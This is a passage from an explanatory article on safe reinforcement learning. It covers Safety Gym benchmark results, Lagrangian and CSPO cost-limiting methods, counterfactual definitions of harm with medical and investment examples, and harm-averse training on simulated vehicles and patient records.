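Designers can also apply a limit at each step. Kushwaha and colleagues list robot motors with a maximum torque, cars that must keep a minimum distance and drones that must stay within a band of altitudes. A motor may break the first time it exceeds its limit, even if its average torque is low. Engineers often enforce such limits with a separate filter that blocks or corrects unsafe actions.

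A limit at every state stops an agent from offsetting one very dangerous moment with many safe ones. Small permitted risks still add up. If every step may carry a 0.001 chance of collision, an agent can cause one collision per 1,000 steps on average. A limit of zero allows no risk but, like a very large penalty, would keep the robot parked.

A check on the present step can also come too late, because an agent may become unable to avoid failure before it incurs any cost. Ganai and colleagues therefore estimate the probability that a policy will break the limit at any later time. If the safest policy has no risk of doing so, their method requires zero cost and maximises reward within that requirement. If even the safest policy may fail, the method gives more weight to reducing total cost and returning to safety, in proportion to the probability of failure.

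They contrast this with an earlier method that minimised the worst single violation once safety was impossible. Under that rule, an agent could keep committing smaller violations indefinitely. Minimising total violations instead largely fixes this. In the yard, where staying put carries no risk, their method would also forbid both delivery routes.

### The Safety Gym comparison

In 2019, Ray and colleagues released Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks for comparing algorithms that must keep cost within a limit. The three robots are a simple one that moves on a flat surface, a wheeled car and a four-legged walker. The three tasks are reaching a goal, pressing buttons and pushing a box. Each combination of robot and task has two levels of hazard, which makes 18 environments, and nine more have no hazards.

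The hazards include forbidden areas on the floor, fragile vases, fixed pillars and moving objects. Their positions change at random in each episode, so an agent can't memorise a safe path. By default, a step has a cost of 1 if the robot does anything unsafe and 0 otherwise. The easier version of the goal task includes a vase that the robot can hit without adding to the cost.

The researchers limited expected cost to 25 per episode of 1,000 steps. An agent could stay within that limit by acting unsafely at every step of one episode in forty and safely in the rest.

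They tested two standard training algorithms, PPO and TRPO, which ignored the costs, along with Lagrangian versions of both and CPO. These are the averages over all 18 environments, with ordinary PPO set to 1:

| Algorithm | Reward | Excess over budget | Cost during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
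| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The Lagrangian versions nearly met the budget but lost between two thirds and three quarters of the reward. CPO kept most of the reward, but also more than half of the excess cost, despite its guarantee. Ray and colleagues blame errors in its approximations and note that the result contradicts the original CPO experiments. Their comparison has some weaknesses, since they tuned each type of algorithm by hand, used only three runs per environment, and left out a failure predictor used in the original CPO experiments.

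With the four-legged robot, PPO-Lagrangian earned essentially no reward, and TRPO-Lagrangian earned about 5% of what PPO did. Both stayed close to the budget, but only by achieving almost nothing, like the simulated cars that barely moved under a collision penalty.

Achiam, who had helped develop CPO, writes that the benchmark exposed CPO's limits and prompted a return to Lagrangian methods. This led to PID Lagrangian control, which borrows from the controllers engineers use to hold a temperature or speed steady. The ordinary multiplier depends on the accumulated excess cost. The PID version also responds to the present excess and to how fast the cost is rising, so it can raise the penalty before a large excess builds up. Achiam reports much better stability in Safety Gym.

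### Cost estimates that are too low

Agents still exceed their cost budgets during training, partly because they underestimate future costs. Gao and colleagues compared estimated costs with actual costs averaged over 1,000 episodes and found that the estimates were consistently too low for both CPO and PID Lagrangian control.

The error comes from choosing the lowest of several noisy estimates. Suppose two actions each have a true future cost of 10, and the agent's estimate for each is equally likely to be 8 or 12. Each estimate is right on average, but the lower of the two is 8 three times out of four, so it averages 9. With ten actions, the average of the lowest estimate falls almost to 8. An agent trying to reduce its cost picks the action with the lowest estimate, which is often one whose cost it has underestimated. It then uses that estimate to calculate the costs of earlier states,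 which spreads the error to them.

Gao and colleagues' method, MICE, stores states where the agent incurred a cost. When the agent reaches a similar state, the method adds an extra cost based on that state's distance from the ten nearest stored states. It raises or lowers the extra cost according to whether recent estimates were too low or too high, and phases it out as training goes on.

The main tests of MICE covered eight tasks with a cost limit of 25, using six runs of ten million steps for each method. MICE broke the limit much less than the methods it built on, with similar reward, and its cost estimates were close to the true values. On four running tasks with a speed restriction, it stayed within the limit throughout training. Adding a fixed amount to every cost estimate didn't work as well. Adding 5 led to more violations than adding 3, so raising all the estimates was not enough.

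The memory has a drawback when the harm is to people, because the agent has to enter a dangerous state before it can remember it. Gao and colleagues suggest filling the memory from existing records where gathering unsafe experience is too expensive, as in driving. They also note that the costs from their simulator contained no errors, while readings from real sensors might.

### Multipliers that react late

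Another problem is that the multiplier rises only after the agent has gone over the budget, and keeps rising until the cost comes back down. By then the multiplier may be so large that it makes the agent overcautious, and it falls only slowly. The robot's nine-round cycle is a simple example.

Belouadah and colleagues designed CSPO to shorten the delay. While the cost is over the budget, the algorithm uses a larger multiplier:

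λ + αw(J_c − d)

The extra term disappears as soon as the cost is back within the budget, so it doesn't change which policy is best. The factor w is smaller where changing the policy affects cost more, which helps avoid overshooting. The parameter α sets how much of the excess cost the algorithm tries to remove at once. The experiments used 0.3 for navigation tasks and 0.85 for running tasks.

They compared CSPO with eleven other algorithms on nine tasks, again with a limit of 25. CSPO's average cost at the end of training was below 25 on all nine, while PPO-Lagrangian's was above it on four. CPO did worse on some tasks, with an average cost of 33.3 on the one where a car presses buttons. But on a running task with a two-legged "cheetah", another algorithm also met the limit and earned more reward than CSPO (2,871 versus 2,008).

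The researchers also measured recovery during training. An epoch is 20,000 steps, and a full run lasts 500 epochs. The first number in each pair is for CSPO and the second for PPO-Lagrangian:

| Task | Final cost | Epochs to get back within the limit | Epochs over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple robot, goal | 23.7 / 22.0 | 3.1 / 7.1 | 66 / 112 |
| Simple robot, buttons | 24.4 / 24.1 | 3.7 / 5.1 | 104 / 83 |
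| Car, buttons | 23.4 / 25.8 | 4.5 / 11.8 | 116 / 214 |
| Four-legged runner | 24.5 / 24.3 | 5.2 / 14.0 | 123 / 122 |
| One-legged hopper | 7.1 / 22.6 | 2.3 / 20.7 | 13 / 83 |

CSPO got back within the limit faster than PPO-Lagrangian on all nine tasks, but it didn't always exceed the limit less often. The button task with the simple robot is one example. On the four-legged runner, CSPO was over the limit for about a quarter of the run. That may be acceptable in a simulator, but not for a robot learning among people.

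Belouadah and colleagues warn that their method may work less well when costs are rare, because its estimates become noisy. The ordinary multiplier has the same problem. In these tests agents incurred costs many times per episode, but the delivery robot's budget is one collision in 200 trips. If the robot updates its multiplier after every 20 trips by route A, it will see no collision in 82% of the batches. With η = 10,000, each of those batches lowers λ by 50, even though route A exceeds the budget. A batch with one collision raises λ by 450. The robot would need about 5,000 trips per update, including about 25 collisions, to measure a rate of 0.005 with a standard error of 0.001.

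## What harm is: being worse off than one would have been

Penalties and budgets both rely on a recorded cost, which doesn't show whether the agent made anyone worse off. If a man in the yard has a heart attack and falls against the delivery robot, the bumper registers a collision, although he would have fallen anyway. The bumper registered nothing when the woman jumped out of the way and broke her wrist, but she would have been fine if the robot had stayed parked.

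The counterfactual comparative account of harm compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise. As Hanna (2015) puts it in *Harm*, an event harms someone overall if it leaves her worse off than she is in the closest possible world without it, meaning the world that otherwise differs least from ours. Philosophers have raised many objections, and Klocksiem's *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm* (2012) addresses five, including the complaint that the account does not clearly distinguish harming people from failing to benefit them. Even so, accounts of this kind remain dominant, according to the philosopher Adam Wingårdh, whose new paper is the subject of LSE's *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026). Wingårdh thinks objections based on special cases have limited force.

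### Benefit, harm and harm aversion

*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) turns the account into a formula that an agent can use. The formula requires a default action to compare with, a utility function U that measures how well off a person is, and a structural causal model. The model lists the hidden factors that differ between people, such as an allergy, and gives the outcome of each action, including actions that nobody took, for each combination of factors.

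To find how much harm an action did, one would:

1. Use the observed outcome to update the probabilities of the hidden factors.
2. Work out, for each combination of factors, what would have happened under the default action.
3. Subtract the person's actual utility from the utility under the default, and count any negative result as zero.
4. Average the results, weighted by the updated probabilities.

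In short,

h = E[max(0, U(default) − U(actual))]

Benefit, b, is the same with the two utilities swapped. Before anyone acts, the agent can average h and b over all the outcomes an action might have. Every difference in utility is either a benefit or a harm, so for any action a

E[U(a)] − E[U(default)] = E[b] − E[h]

An agent that maximises expected utility will therefore accept one more unit of harm for anything over one more unit of benefit. To make it more careful, Richens and colleagues replace U with the harm-penalised utility

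U − βh

where β is the harm aversion. With β = 2, the agent accepts an extra unit of harm only if it brings more than three extra units of benefit.

### Two treatments with the same survival rate

Suppose a disease kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the remaining 20% through an allergic reaction. Both have a survival rate of 80%, but Richens and colleagues write that doctors systematically prefer treatment 1.

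A patient who dies after treatment 1 would have died untreated, so the treatment did her no harm. A patient who dies after treatment 2 must have been allergic to it. If the allergy is unrelated to whether a patient would survive the disease untreated, there is a 50% chance that she would have lived without the treatment. Therefore, 10% of all patients given treatment 2 are killed by it but would have survived without it.

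| | Survival | Benefit | Harm | Harm-penalised utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Treatment 1 | 80% | 30% | 0 | 0.8 |
| Treatment 2 | 80% | 40% | 10% | 0.8 − 0.1β |

An agent with any β above zero prefers treatment 1. If only treatment 2 is available, an agent with β below 3 will give it. An agent with β above 3 will leave patients untreated, and 50% of them will die instead of 20%.

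Statisticians have had much the same argument about precision medicine. According to *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022), Dawid and Senn defend treating a patient whenever the average effect is positive, which corresponds to β = 0, while Mueller and Pearl want doctors to give harm extra weight.

Setting β low also causes problems. Beckers and colleagues discuss a hospital that could kill a healthy passer-by and use his organs to save five patients. If utility is the number of people alive and the default is to leave everyone alone, killing him is worth 5 − β and sparing him is worth 1, so an agent with β below 4 would kill him. No single β would make an agent both give treatment 2 and spare the passer-by, since giving the treatment requires a β below 3 and sparing him requires one above 4. People probably judge the cases differently because each patient who takes treatment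 2 can expect to gain from it, while the passer-by can only lose, a difference that summing harms over everyone ignores.

### A risk-averse agent cancels an investment

Engineers often make an agent careful by penalising risk. Richens and colleagues use an investment example to show how this differs from harm aversion. Alice has invested $80, and her return follows a normal distribution with a mean of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a trade that adds $10 to whatever she gets, or cancel the investment and give her back her $80. The default is to leave the investment alone.

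An assistant that maximises the expected return multiplies the investment by 20, which would turn a $100 loss into a $2,000 loss.

A risk-averse assistant applies a penalty equal to the variance of the return times a weight. By the paper's formulas, it enlarges the investment by a factor of at least 1.6 if the weight is below about 0.0031, and cancels it if the weight is higher. It never makes the $10 trade, even though Alice would always come out $10 ahead of the default. The trade leaves the variance of her return unchanged, and the assistant penalises that variance even though the market caused it. Conditional value at risk would also favour cancelling, because the worst 5% of returns average about −$96 even with the extra $10.

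Cancelling can harm Alice, because the market would have returned more than $80 in 58% of cases. The expected harm is about $51, so a harm-averse assistant never cancels. It makes the $10 trade if its harm aversion, β, is above about 11.9. Below that, it multiplies the investment by 20, as the assistant that ignores harm does, so modest harm aversion does not protect Alice.

Whether cancelling is a mistake depends on what Alice wants. Someone who can't afford to lose money might be grateful for the cancellation. But if she minds losses her assistant caused more than losses the market caused, a penalty on variance can't represent that preference.

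### The theorem about outcome-based objectives

Engineers could deal with the two treatments by telling the agent to count a death after treatment 2 as worse than a death after treatment 1. This works while the treatments and patients stay the same. Richens and colleagues proved that no adjustment of this kind works in every environment. Their theorem has these premises:

- The objective depends only on the situation, the action and the outcome. Ordinary rewards, cost penalties and human ratings all qualify, and an engineer can calculate their averages from outcome data.
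- Harm means counterfactual harm, measured against a fixed default action.
- An action is needlessly harmful if some other action has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm.
- Outcomes matter to the person. For the default and at least two other actions, the best result of each is better than the worst result of any other. This excludes, for example, a patient who would rather die treated than live untreated.
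- The environment can change in any way that affects how actions lead to outcomes. The agent may retrain afterwards, but with the same objective.

For any such objective, therefore, there is some change after which the agent can maximise it and still be needlessly harmful.

The proof uses pairs of environments that have identical outcome data but different amounts of harm. Suppose drugs A and B both have a survival rate of 80%, and half of untreated patients survive. In one environment, everyone who dies on drug A would also have died without treatment, while in the other they would all have survived without it. Drug B is like treatment 2 in both environments.

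| | Harm from drug A | Harm from drug B |
|---|---|---|
| Drug A kills nobody who would have lived | 0 | 10% |
| Drug A kills only people who would have lived | 20% | 10% |

The survival rates are the same in both worlds, so an outcome-based objective gives each drug the same score in both. If drug A scores higher than drug B, the agent is needlessly harmful in the second row, and if drug B scores higher, it is needlessly harmful in the first. If the two drugs tie, the agent could make either mistake.

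Richens and colleagues start the general proof with two actions of equal expected utility. If one does more harm, they mix it with the default action, which does none, until both options do equal harm. They can then raise or lower the harm from one action without changing any outcome data.

The theorem's "any objective" is too strong, because there is an exception. An objective that gives 1 for the default action and 0 for any other action is never needlessly harmful, since the default causes no harm by definition. The proof avoids this case by restricting which actions the agent can choose. An agent that always took the default would be of little use, so the exception matters little for outcome-based objectives in practice.

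A larger limitation is that the theorem proves only that a bad change exists, not how likely it is or how much harm would follow. For an agent that maximises the patient's own utility, the proof also needs an exact tie. If drug A saved 80.1% of patients and drug B 80%, choosing drug A would not count as needlessly harmful, even if the 19.9% who died on it would all have lived untreated. Exact ties hardly ever occur in real data, but near-ties do, and many patients would object to that much harm for a gain of 0.1 percentage points. The worry behind the theorem is therefore reasonable, but the proof doesn't show how often it matters in real environments.

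Richens and colleagues also prove that the harm-penalised utility is never needlessly harmful when β is above zero. But the agent has to calculate harm from the correct causal model, and survival data can't show which of the two worlds the agent is in. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) similarly shows that an observer who sees an agent's decisions and their outcomes can put limits on how much harm the agent expects to cause, but generally can't work out the exact amount.

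For agents without a reliable causal model, Richens and colleagues suggest using the largest harm that fits the data. The share of patients who die because of a treatment can't exceed the share who die when treated, or the share who would live without it. Based on survival rates alone, the limit is 20% for both treatment 1 and treatment 2. An agent that uses this limit will be at least as careful as its designers intended, but it can't tell the two treatments apart, and it refuses to give either once β exceeds 1.5.

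### The drug-dose study

Richens and colleagues also tried harm aversion on a model of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. Other researchers had fitted the model to pooled data from randomised trials. It predicts how much a patient's score on a standard symptom scale improves at each daily dose. The default dose is zero.

The dose with the largest average effect is 19.3 mg a day. With β = 100, the best dose falls to 17.3 mg. Near the top of the curve, a slightly lower dose has almost the same average effect but a much lower expected harm. Giving up 0.2% of the effect halves the harm, and giving up 2% reduces it by 90%.

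The harm is tiny to begin with, so these percentages are less impressive than they sound. By the paper's formula and parameters, the expected harm at 19.3 mg is about 0.005 points on the symptom scale, compared with an average improvement of 10.4 points. The 90% reduction therefore avoids less than 0.005 points of harm and gives up about 0.2 points of improvement. This is worthwhile only if β is above about 45. Richens and colleagues argue that medicine calls for a high ratio of benefit to harm, and so for a large β.

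The estimate of harm is also fragile. The model measures utility by the symptom score alone, so it leaves out side effects. It also assumes that part of the random variation in a patient's score would have been the same at any dose, which removes that part from the harm calculation. Outcome data can't confirm this assumption, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the drug at the same time. If that variation did depend on the dose, the harm could be much larger than 0.005 points.

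### A rival definition

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default utility instead of a default action. This is a level of well-being that serves as the standard for the situation. An action harms someone if it meets two conditions:

- The person ends up below the default utility.
- The action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

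The definition of "caused" comes from Halpern's work on actual causation. To test whether an action caused an outcome, one changes the action and checks whether the outcome changes, and one may hold other facts as they actually were. The amount of harm is the gap between the person's actual utility and either the default utility or the utility of the better outcome, whichever is lower. If several alternatives would have been better, the largest gap counts.

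*Quantifying Harm* applies this to the two treatments, with being cured as the default utility. Treatment 2 harms the 20% of patients who die from it, including those the disease would have killed. Treatment 1 harms 16%, because four fifths of the patients who die after it would have survived with treatment 2. The paper agrees with Richens and colleagues that treatment 1 is less harmful, but not that it is harmless.

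Richens and colleagues reply that medicine normally measures a drug's harm against a placebo or no treatment. If treatment 1 does not cure a patient whom treatment 2 would have cured, doctors call treatment 1 less effective for her, not harmful. Beckers and colleagues object that when the default is no treatment, a doctor who never treats anyone does no harm. This is a serious problem for anyone who only minimises harm, but it matters less for the harm-penalised utility, which also counts benefits and rejects treatment 2 only when β is above 3.

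The two groups also disagree about how practical the rival definition is to compute. It requires searching through alternative actions and combinations of facts to hold fixed, and the time this takes probably grows exponentially with the number of variables in the worst case. Richens and colleagues point out that it can't handle even their dose model, where the dose can take any value in a range. Beckers and colleagues expect most practical cases to involve few variables, and note that a simpler test of causation is often enough.

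### When a second cause would have done the same damage

Suppose Alice steals Bob's golf clubs, and Eve would have stolen them a moment later if Alice hadn't. Bob would have lost them either way, so the simple counterfactual account implies that Alice didn't harm him. Most people find this result absurd, and philosophers call it the pre-emption problem.

Beckers and colleagues solve this problem with their test of causation. Eve did not steal the clubs. If we hold that fact fixed and remove Alice's theft, Bob keeps the clubs, so Alice caused the loss. Richens and colleagues get the same answer with what they call path-specific harm, which counts only the direct effect of Alice's action on Bob and leaves out its effect on Eve.

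Beckers and colleagues complain that this gives the modeller too much freedom, since Richens and colleagues have no rule for deciding which effects to leave out. Richens and colleagues reply with two cases that have the same causal structure. In one, a thief takes $1 from Bob, which stops another thief from taking $2. In the other, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who can't stop her, shoots him to spare him the pain. Most people would say that the thief harmed Bob, but many would say that Alice didn't. A formula based only on causal structure must treat the two cases alike. The reply shows why a modeller may want the freedom, but it also partly concedes the complaint, because the moral judgement becomes an input to the calculation rather than a result of it.

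Holding facts fixed can also produce strange results. Richens and colleagues imagine a soldier drowning in a river while his officer stands on the bank. One enemy sniper will shoot the soldier if the officer attempts a rescue, and another will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays put and the soldier dies, as he would have whatever the officer did. But if we hold fixed that the first sniper didn't shoot, a rescue would have saved him, so the rival definition implies that the officer harmed him.

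### Failing to help

On the simple counterfactual account, Batman harms Robin by deciding not to give him a set of golf clubs, because Robin would have been better off with them. Richens and colleagues solve this omission problem with a default action, not giving the clubs, while Beckers and colleagues use a default utility, Robin's well-being without the clubs.

Either default can change with the circumstances. A shop assistant who refuses to hand over clubs that a customer has paid for does harm the customer. Beckers and colleagues add that a diner who leaves no tip harms the waiter in the United States, but not in European countries where waiters don't expect tips.

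The two definitions give different answers when several people are involved. Suppose Alice doesn't give Bob a golf club, and Eve then robs him, which she wouldn't have dared do if he had been holding one. The robbery should count as harm, so the default utility has to be higher than Bob's utility after being robbed. But then Alice also counts as harming him, because he would have been safe with her club. Richens and colleagues avoid this by giving Alice her own default action, which is to keep her clubs. Their approach seems better here, since what people owe Bob depends on who they are.

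Philosophers disagree about whether the original account needs such repairs. Hanna defends it against the problems of omission and pre-emption. De Villiers-Botha, in a paper also titled *Harm*, argues that the defence fails and that both problems arise because the account claims to be neutral about what well-being is. Thieme, in *The question‐centered account of harm and benefit*, keeps the comparison but restricts it to alternatives relevant to the question at hand.

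### Choosing the default

Most of these solutions depend on somebody choosing the right default, and neither side offers a general rule for doing so. The choice can reverse the ranking of the two treatments. This table shows the share of patients harmed under the definition of Richens and colleagues, if each patient's response to one treatment is unrelated to the others:

| Default action | No treatment | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
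|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0 | 0 | 10% |
| Treatment 1 | 30% | 0 | 16% |
| Treatment 2 | 40% | 16% | 0 |

The default action always has a harm of zero. Beckers and colleagues object to this with the case of a doctor who follows clinical guidelines and prescribes a drug that causes a rare and terrible allergic reaction. If following the guidelines is the default, the prescription counts as harmless, which is plainly wrong. Richens and colleagues answer that the default is only a baseline for comparison and need not be the normal or correct action. Comparing the drug with no drug tests whether it hurt the patient, while comparing the doctor's action with the guidelines tests whether the doctor was negligent.

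This is a fair answer for an investigator, who can ask one question after another. It helps less with an agent that must choose an action, because the designers have to set a default in advance. If they choose current practice, the agent counts none of the deaths that current practice causes as harm.

A default utility has similar problems. In an example from Beckers and colleagues, a medicine keeps a patient stable with a utility of 0.5, while surgery either cures her completely, for a utility of 1, or kills her, for a utility of 0. If the default is full health, the medicine does 0.5 harm, and surgery does less expected harm as long as the risk of death is below 50%. If she is used to the medicine and the default is 0.5, the medicine does no harm, and surgery does some expected harm however small the risk of death. Beckers and colleagues see this as a sensible reason not to gamble when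 a good enough result is certain. But a doctor who only minimised harm would then refuse an operation that cures 999 patients in 1,000. With the medicine as the default action, the harm-penalised utility would favour that operation unless β were above 998.

Another option is to compare people with how they were before the event, which *What it means for an event to harm* defends as a "historical baseline". This removes the need to pick a default action. But if a patient was already getting worse, somebody still has to decide whether the treatment or the disease caused the decline.

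Whether an action counts as harm also depends on which alternatives the model includes. Beckers and colleagues describe a self-driving car that steers into a safety fence to avoid a stationary vehicle and injures its driver, Bob. The manufacturer allowed the car only two options, hitting the fence or hitting the vehicle, and hitting the vehicle would have injured Bob more, so the manufacturer can argue that the car was justified. Bob says the car should have alerted him, because he could have steered around the vehicle. If the model includes that option and Bob is right about his driving, the car left him worse off than he would have been had it alerted him.

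The delivery robot's designers would face the same choices. If the default is that the robot stays parked, refusing to carry urgent medicine harms nobody, even if the patient dies waiting. The same refusal could count as causing the patient's death if the default is that a human courier makes the delivery.

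## Training with penalties that compare against a default action

A penalty on recorded cost can punish an agent for accidents it could not prevent. Suppose that on 1% of trips somebody stumbles into the delivery robot whatever it does, even if it stays parked. The budget allows 0.005 collisions per trip, so every policy exceeds it by at least 0.005. With the step size from the earlier example, η = 10,000, the Lagrange multiplier λ rises by at least 50 each training round. Within 160 rounds it passes 8,000 and the robot stops moving. But the parked robot is still over the budget, so λ rises without limit.

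Vaskov, Schwarting and Baker add in *Do No Harm* (2024) that such growth destabilises learning. Engineers usually avoid it by starting each training run somewhere easy, such as at rest in the middle of a track. The agent then gets little practice close to danger and may behave badly when it gets there. Vaskov and colleagues instead penalise the agent only for violations that a default policy would have avoided or made less severe.

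### Comparing with hard braking

The method starts with the viability kernel, the set of states from which some series of actions can keep the agent within its safety limits, whatever random events occur. An agent inside the kernel can avoid a violation, so a violation there should carry a heavy penalty. The further the agent is outside the kernel, the less any action can change the result. Computing the exact kernel is intractable for the vehicles studied, so the method instead uses the set of states from which the default policy stays safe. In the tests, the default policy is to brake as hard as possible.

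The obvious constraint, that the agent's average violation be no worse than the default's, lets good results in some runs offset bad results in others. Suppose the default action is to brake hard. Half of all runs start on a slope, where braking leaves the robot a metre past the safety line, and half start on flat ground, where braking always stops it in time. The default's average overshoot is 0.5 metres. An agent that never overshoots on the slope but overshoots by a metre on flat ground has the same average, so it satisfies the constraint.

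A stricter constraint compares the expected violations of the two policies at every state the agent visits. It would catch the overshoot on flat ground, but it still averages over anything the state doesn't include. Suppose the state doesn't include whether the ground is dry or icy, and the two are equally likely. Braking works on dry ground and overshoots by a metre on ice, while swerving does the reverse. Both overshoot by 0.5 metres on average, so the constraint allows the swerve.

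The strictest version limits counterfactual harm, as Richens and colleagues define it, but compares the worst violation in each run instead of a person's well-being. To estimate this harm during training, the program:

1. runs the agent from a state and stores the random factors that occurred, such as the grip of the road;
2. goes back to that state and runs the default policy for a few steps with the same random factors;
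3. uses a learned estimate for what would have happened after those steps;
4. counts the amount by which the agent's violation exceeds the default's.

In the swerving example, the expected harm is 0.5 metres, because half the time the ground is dry and the swerve overshoots when braking would not have. Training requires expected harm to be zero. An agent can always achieve this by copying the default, so unavoidable accidents no longer raise the multiplier.

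### The rover and the tractor-trailer

Vaskov and colleagues tested these constraints on two simulated vehicles. A rover had to drive round a U-shaped corridor with unknown grip, and a tractor had to park its trailer. For the tractor, the size of a violation grew with the square of its speed, to reflect the severity of a crash. They ran each trained agent from 20,000 random starts. Hard braking would have failed from half of the rover's starts and 22% of the tractor's.

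In this table, "safe" is the share of runs without a violation, counting only runs where the default would have been safe. "Harm" is the share of runs in which the agent did worse than the default.

| Constraint on | Rover: safe | Rover: harm | Tractor: safe | Tractor: harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst violation, easy starts only | 93% | 10% | 91% | 18% |
| Chance of a violation, easy starts only | 96% | 5% | 94% | 16% |
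| Average violation, compared with the default's | 96% | 6% | 80% | 23% |
| Expected difference at each state | 97% | 5% | 92% | 14% |
| Size of counterfactual harm | 96% | 5% | 94% | 11% |
| Probability of counterfactual harm | 99% | 2% | 93% | 17% |

Limiting harm gave the best result on both vehicles, but a different version worked best for each. For the rover, limiting the probability of harm worked best, and limiting its size did no better than an older method. For the tractor, the reverse was true. Vaskov and colleagues explain that the tractor often had to brake at exactly the maximum to avoid doing any harm, which an agent that picks its actions partly at random rarely does. The tractor's results also confirm the weakness of comparing overall averages, which produced the least safe agent in the table.

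Both measures use hard braking as the standard, which favours agents trained with the same standard. However, the tractor trained to limit the size of harm also had the fewest and mildest violations overall, including those that braking would not have prevented. The extra simulation added 5% to the rover's training time and 25% to the tractor's.

These experiments depend on a simulator that can rerun the same moment with the same grip and the same noise, which is impossible with records of real patients.

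### Learning from patient records

In *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wu and Shi (2026) try to estimate harm from records of past treatment. They begin with four patients who each have either surgery or medication at two points in time. Surgery at both points gives the highest total outcome, 30, but in half of the eight decisions the patient would have done better on medication. If everyone has surgery first and medication second, the total is 29 and the harm rate falls to a quarter.

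So the second round of surgery leaves two of the four patients worse off, but it adds one point in total because the other patients gain more than those two lose. Choosing medication takes away the other patients' gain, so whether to avoid the surgery is less obvious than it looks from the harm rates. Li and colleagues don't count the lost gain as harm, because medication is the default.

For a patient in state x, the harm rate of action a compared with default a′ is

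HR = P(Y(a) < Y(a′) | x)

where Y(a) is the outcome that the patient would have under action a. It counts how often people end up worse off, not by how much, although Li and colleagues also offer a version that measures the size of the loss. Their training method has two stages:

1. Estimate the harm rate for each recorded decision, multiply it by a harm aversion β, and subtract the result from the recorded outcome.
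2. Train an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm on the adjusted outcomes.

The second stage needs no special algorithm, so researchers can add the adjustment to methods they already use. But the comparison covers only the outcome at the same step. If a treatment helps this month and makes the patient worse next year, the later loss reduces the expected total outcome but doesn't count towards the harm rate.

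### Why data can't give the harm rate

As with the two drugs that had equal survival rates, records don't show how a patient would have done on the other treatment. Li and colleagues fill this gap with an assumed correlation, ρ, between a patient's outcomes under the two actions. If both outcomes follow normal distributions, then

HR = Φ((r′ − r) / √(σ² + σ′² − 2ρσσ′))

where r and σ are the mean and standard deviation under the action, r′ and σ′ are those under the default, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

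Suppose surgery improves the average outcome by 1 point, and outcomes have a standard deviation of 2 under both treatments:

| Assumed correlation ρ | Share of patients harmed by surgery |
|---|---|
| −1 | 40% |
| 0 | 36% |
| 0.5 | 31% |
| 0.9 | 13% |
| 1 | 0 |

The same records fit every row. With ρ = 1, surgery helps every patient by exactly one point, while with lower correlations it helps some a great deal and hurts others. A larger study would estimate the means and standard deviations more precisely but would not help estimate ρ. Li and colleagues recommend trying a range of values for ρ to see whether the conclusions change. Their guarantee on the learned policy's harm assumes that the estimated harm rates are close to the true ones, which requires a correct ρ.

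Another option is the upper bound on harm that Richens and colleagues suggested, which doesn't require a value for ρ. *Trustworthy Policy Learning under the Counterfactual No-Harm Criterion* follows this approach, using an upper bound on the fraction of people a policy harms.

### Results for simulated and synthetic patients

In the simpler of two simulations by Li and colleagues, an agent that ignored harm had an average outcome of 2.304 and an average harm of 0.126. With β = 0.1, the outcome fell by less than 2% and the harm by 44%. Larger values of β soon stopped helping:

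| Harm aversion β | Outcome | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.304 | 0.126 |
| 0.1 | 2.264 | 0.070 |
| 0.3 | 2.060 | 0.047 |
| 0.5 | 1.712 | 0.043 |
| 0.9 | 0.981 | 0.043 |

Choosing treatments at random gave an outcome score of 1.548. At β = 0.9, the careful agent's outcomes were much worse than that, and it caused no less harm than at β = 0.5.

Both simulations set ρ to 1, and in their equations treatment changes the outcome by the same amount for everyone in the same state. A well-trained agent would therefore do harm only when it accepts a loss now for a later gain. The simulations are a fair test of the algorithm, but they leave out the hidden differences between patients that motivated the method.

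The HIV experiment comes closer to medical practice. It used 8,916 synthetic patients, with monthly measurements over five years and four combinations of drugs, one of which served as the default. The agent that ignored harm had an estimated outcome of 6.063 and a harm rate of 26.8%. The treatment choices in the data scored 3.345 and 38.3%. These are the results for the harm-averse agent, with the outcome first and the harm rate second:

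| | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 3 | 5.324 / 12.2% | 5.317 / 12.6% | 5.701 / 13.0% |
| β = 5 | 5.112 / 8.1% | 5.085 / 10.9% | 5.246 / 11.3% |
| β = 7 | 5.095 / 6.5% | 4.901 / 6.5% | 5.066 / 7.7% |

The harm rate fell by at least half in every case, while the outcome fell by between 6% and 19%. This seems to hold whatever the correlation ρ, but the check is limited because the paper lists the same harm rate, 26.8%, for the agent that ignored harm at all three values of ρ. By the paper's own formula, that rate should change with ρ. The table therefore shows how the assumed correlation affects what the agent learns, but not how uncertain the harm rates themselves are.

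### Penalties on side effects

All these methods compare a violation or an outcome that somebody chose to record. Other researchers have tried to protect things that nobody listed, by penalising changes to the agent's surroundings in general. The agent receives

r − λ × d(s, b)

where s is the present state, b is the baseline state that a default would have produced, and d measures how far apart they are.

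Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measure d by what the agent can no longer bring about:

d = (1/N) Σ max(0, R(b, x) − R(s, x))

The sum runs over all N possible states x. R(s, x) measures how easily the agent can get from s to x, from 0 for impossible to 1 for certain. If a room has 100 possible states and an unbroken vase appears in 40 of them, breaking the vase makes those 40 unreachable and gives a penalty of 0.4. Earlier methods checked only whether the agent could return to a baseline state, so they penalized breaking a hundred vases no more than breaking one.

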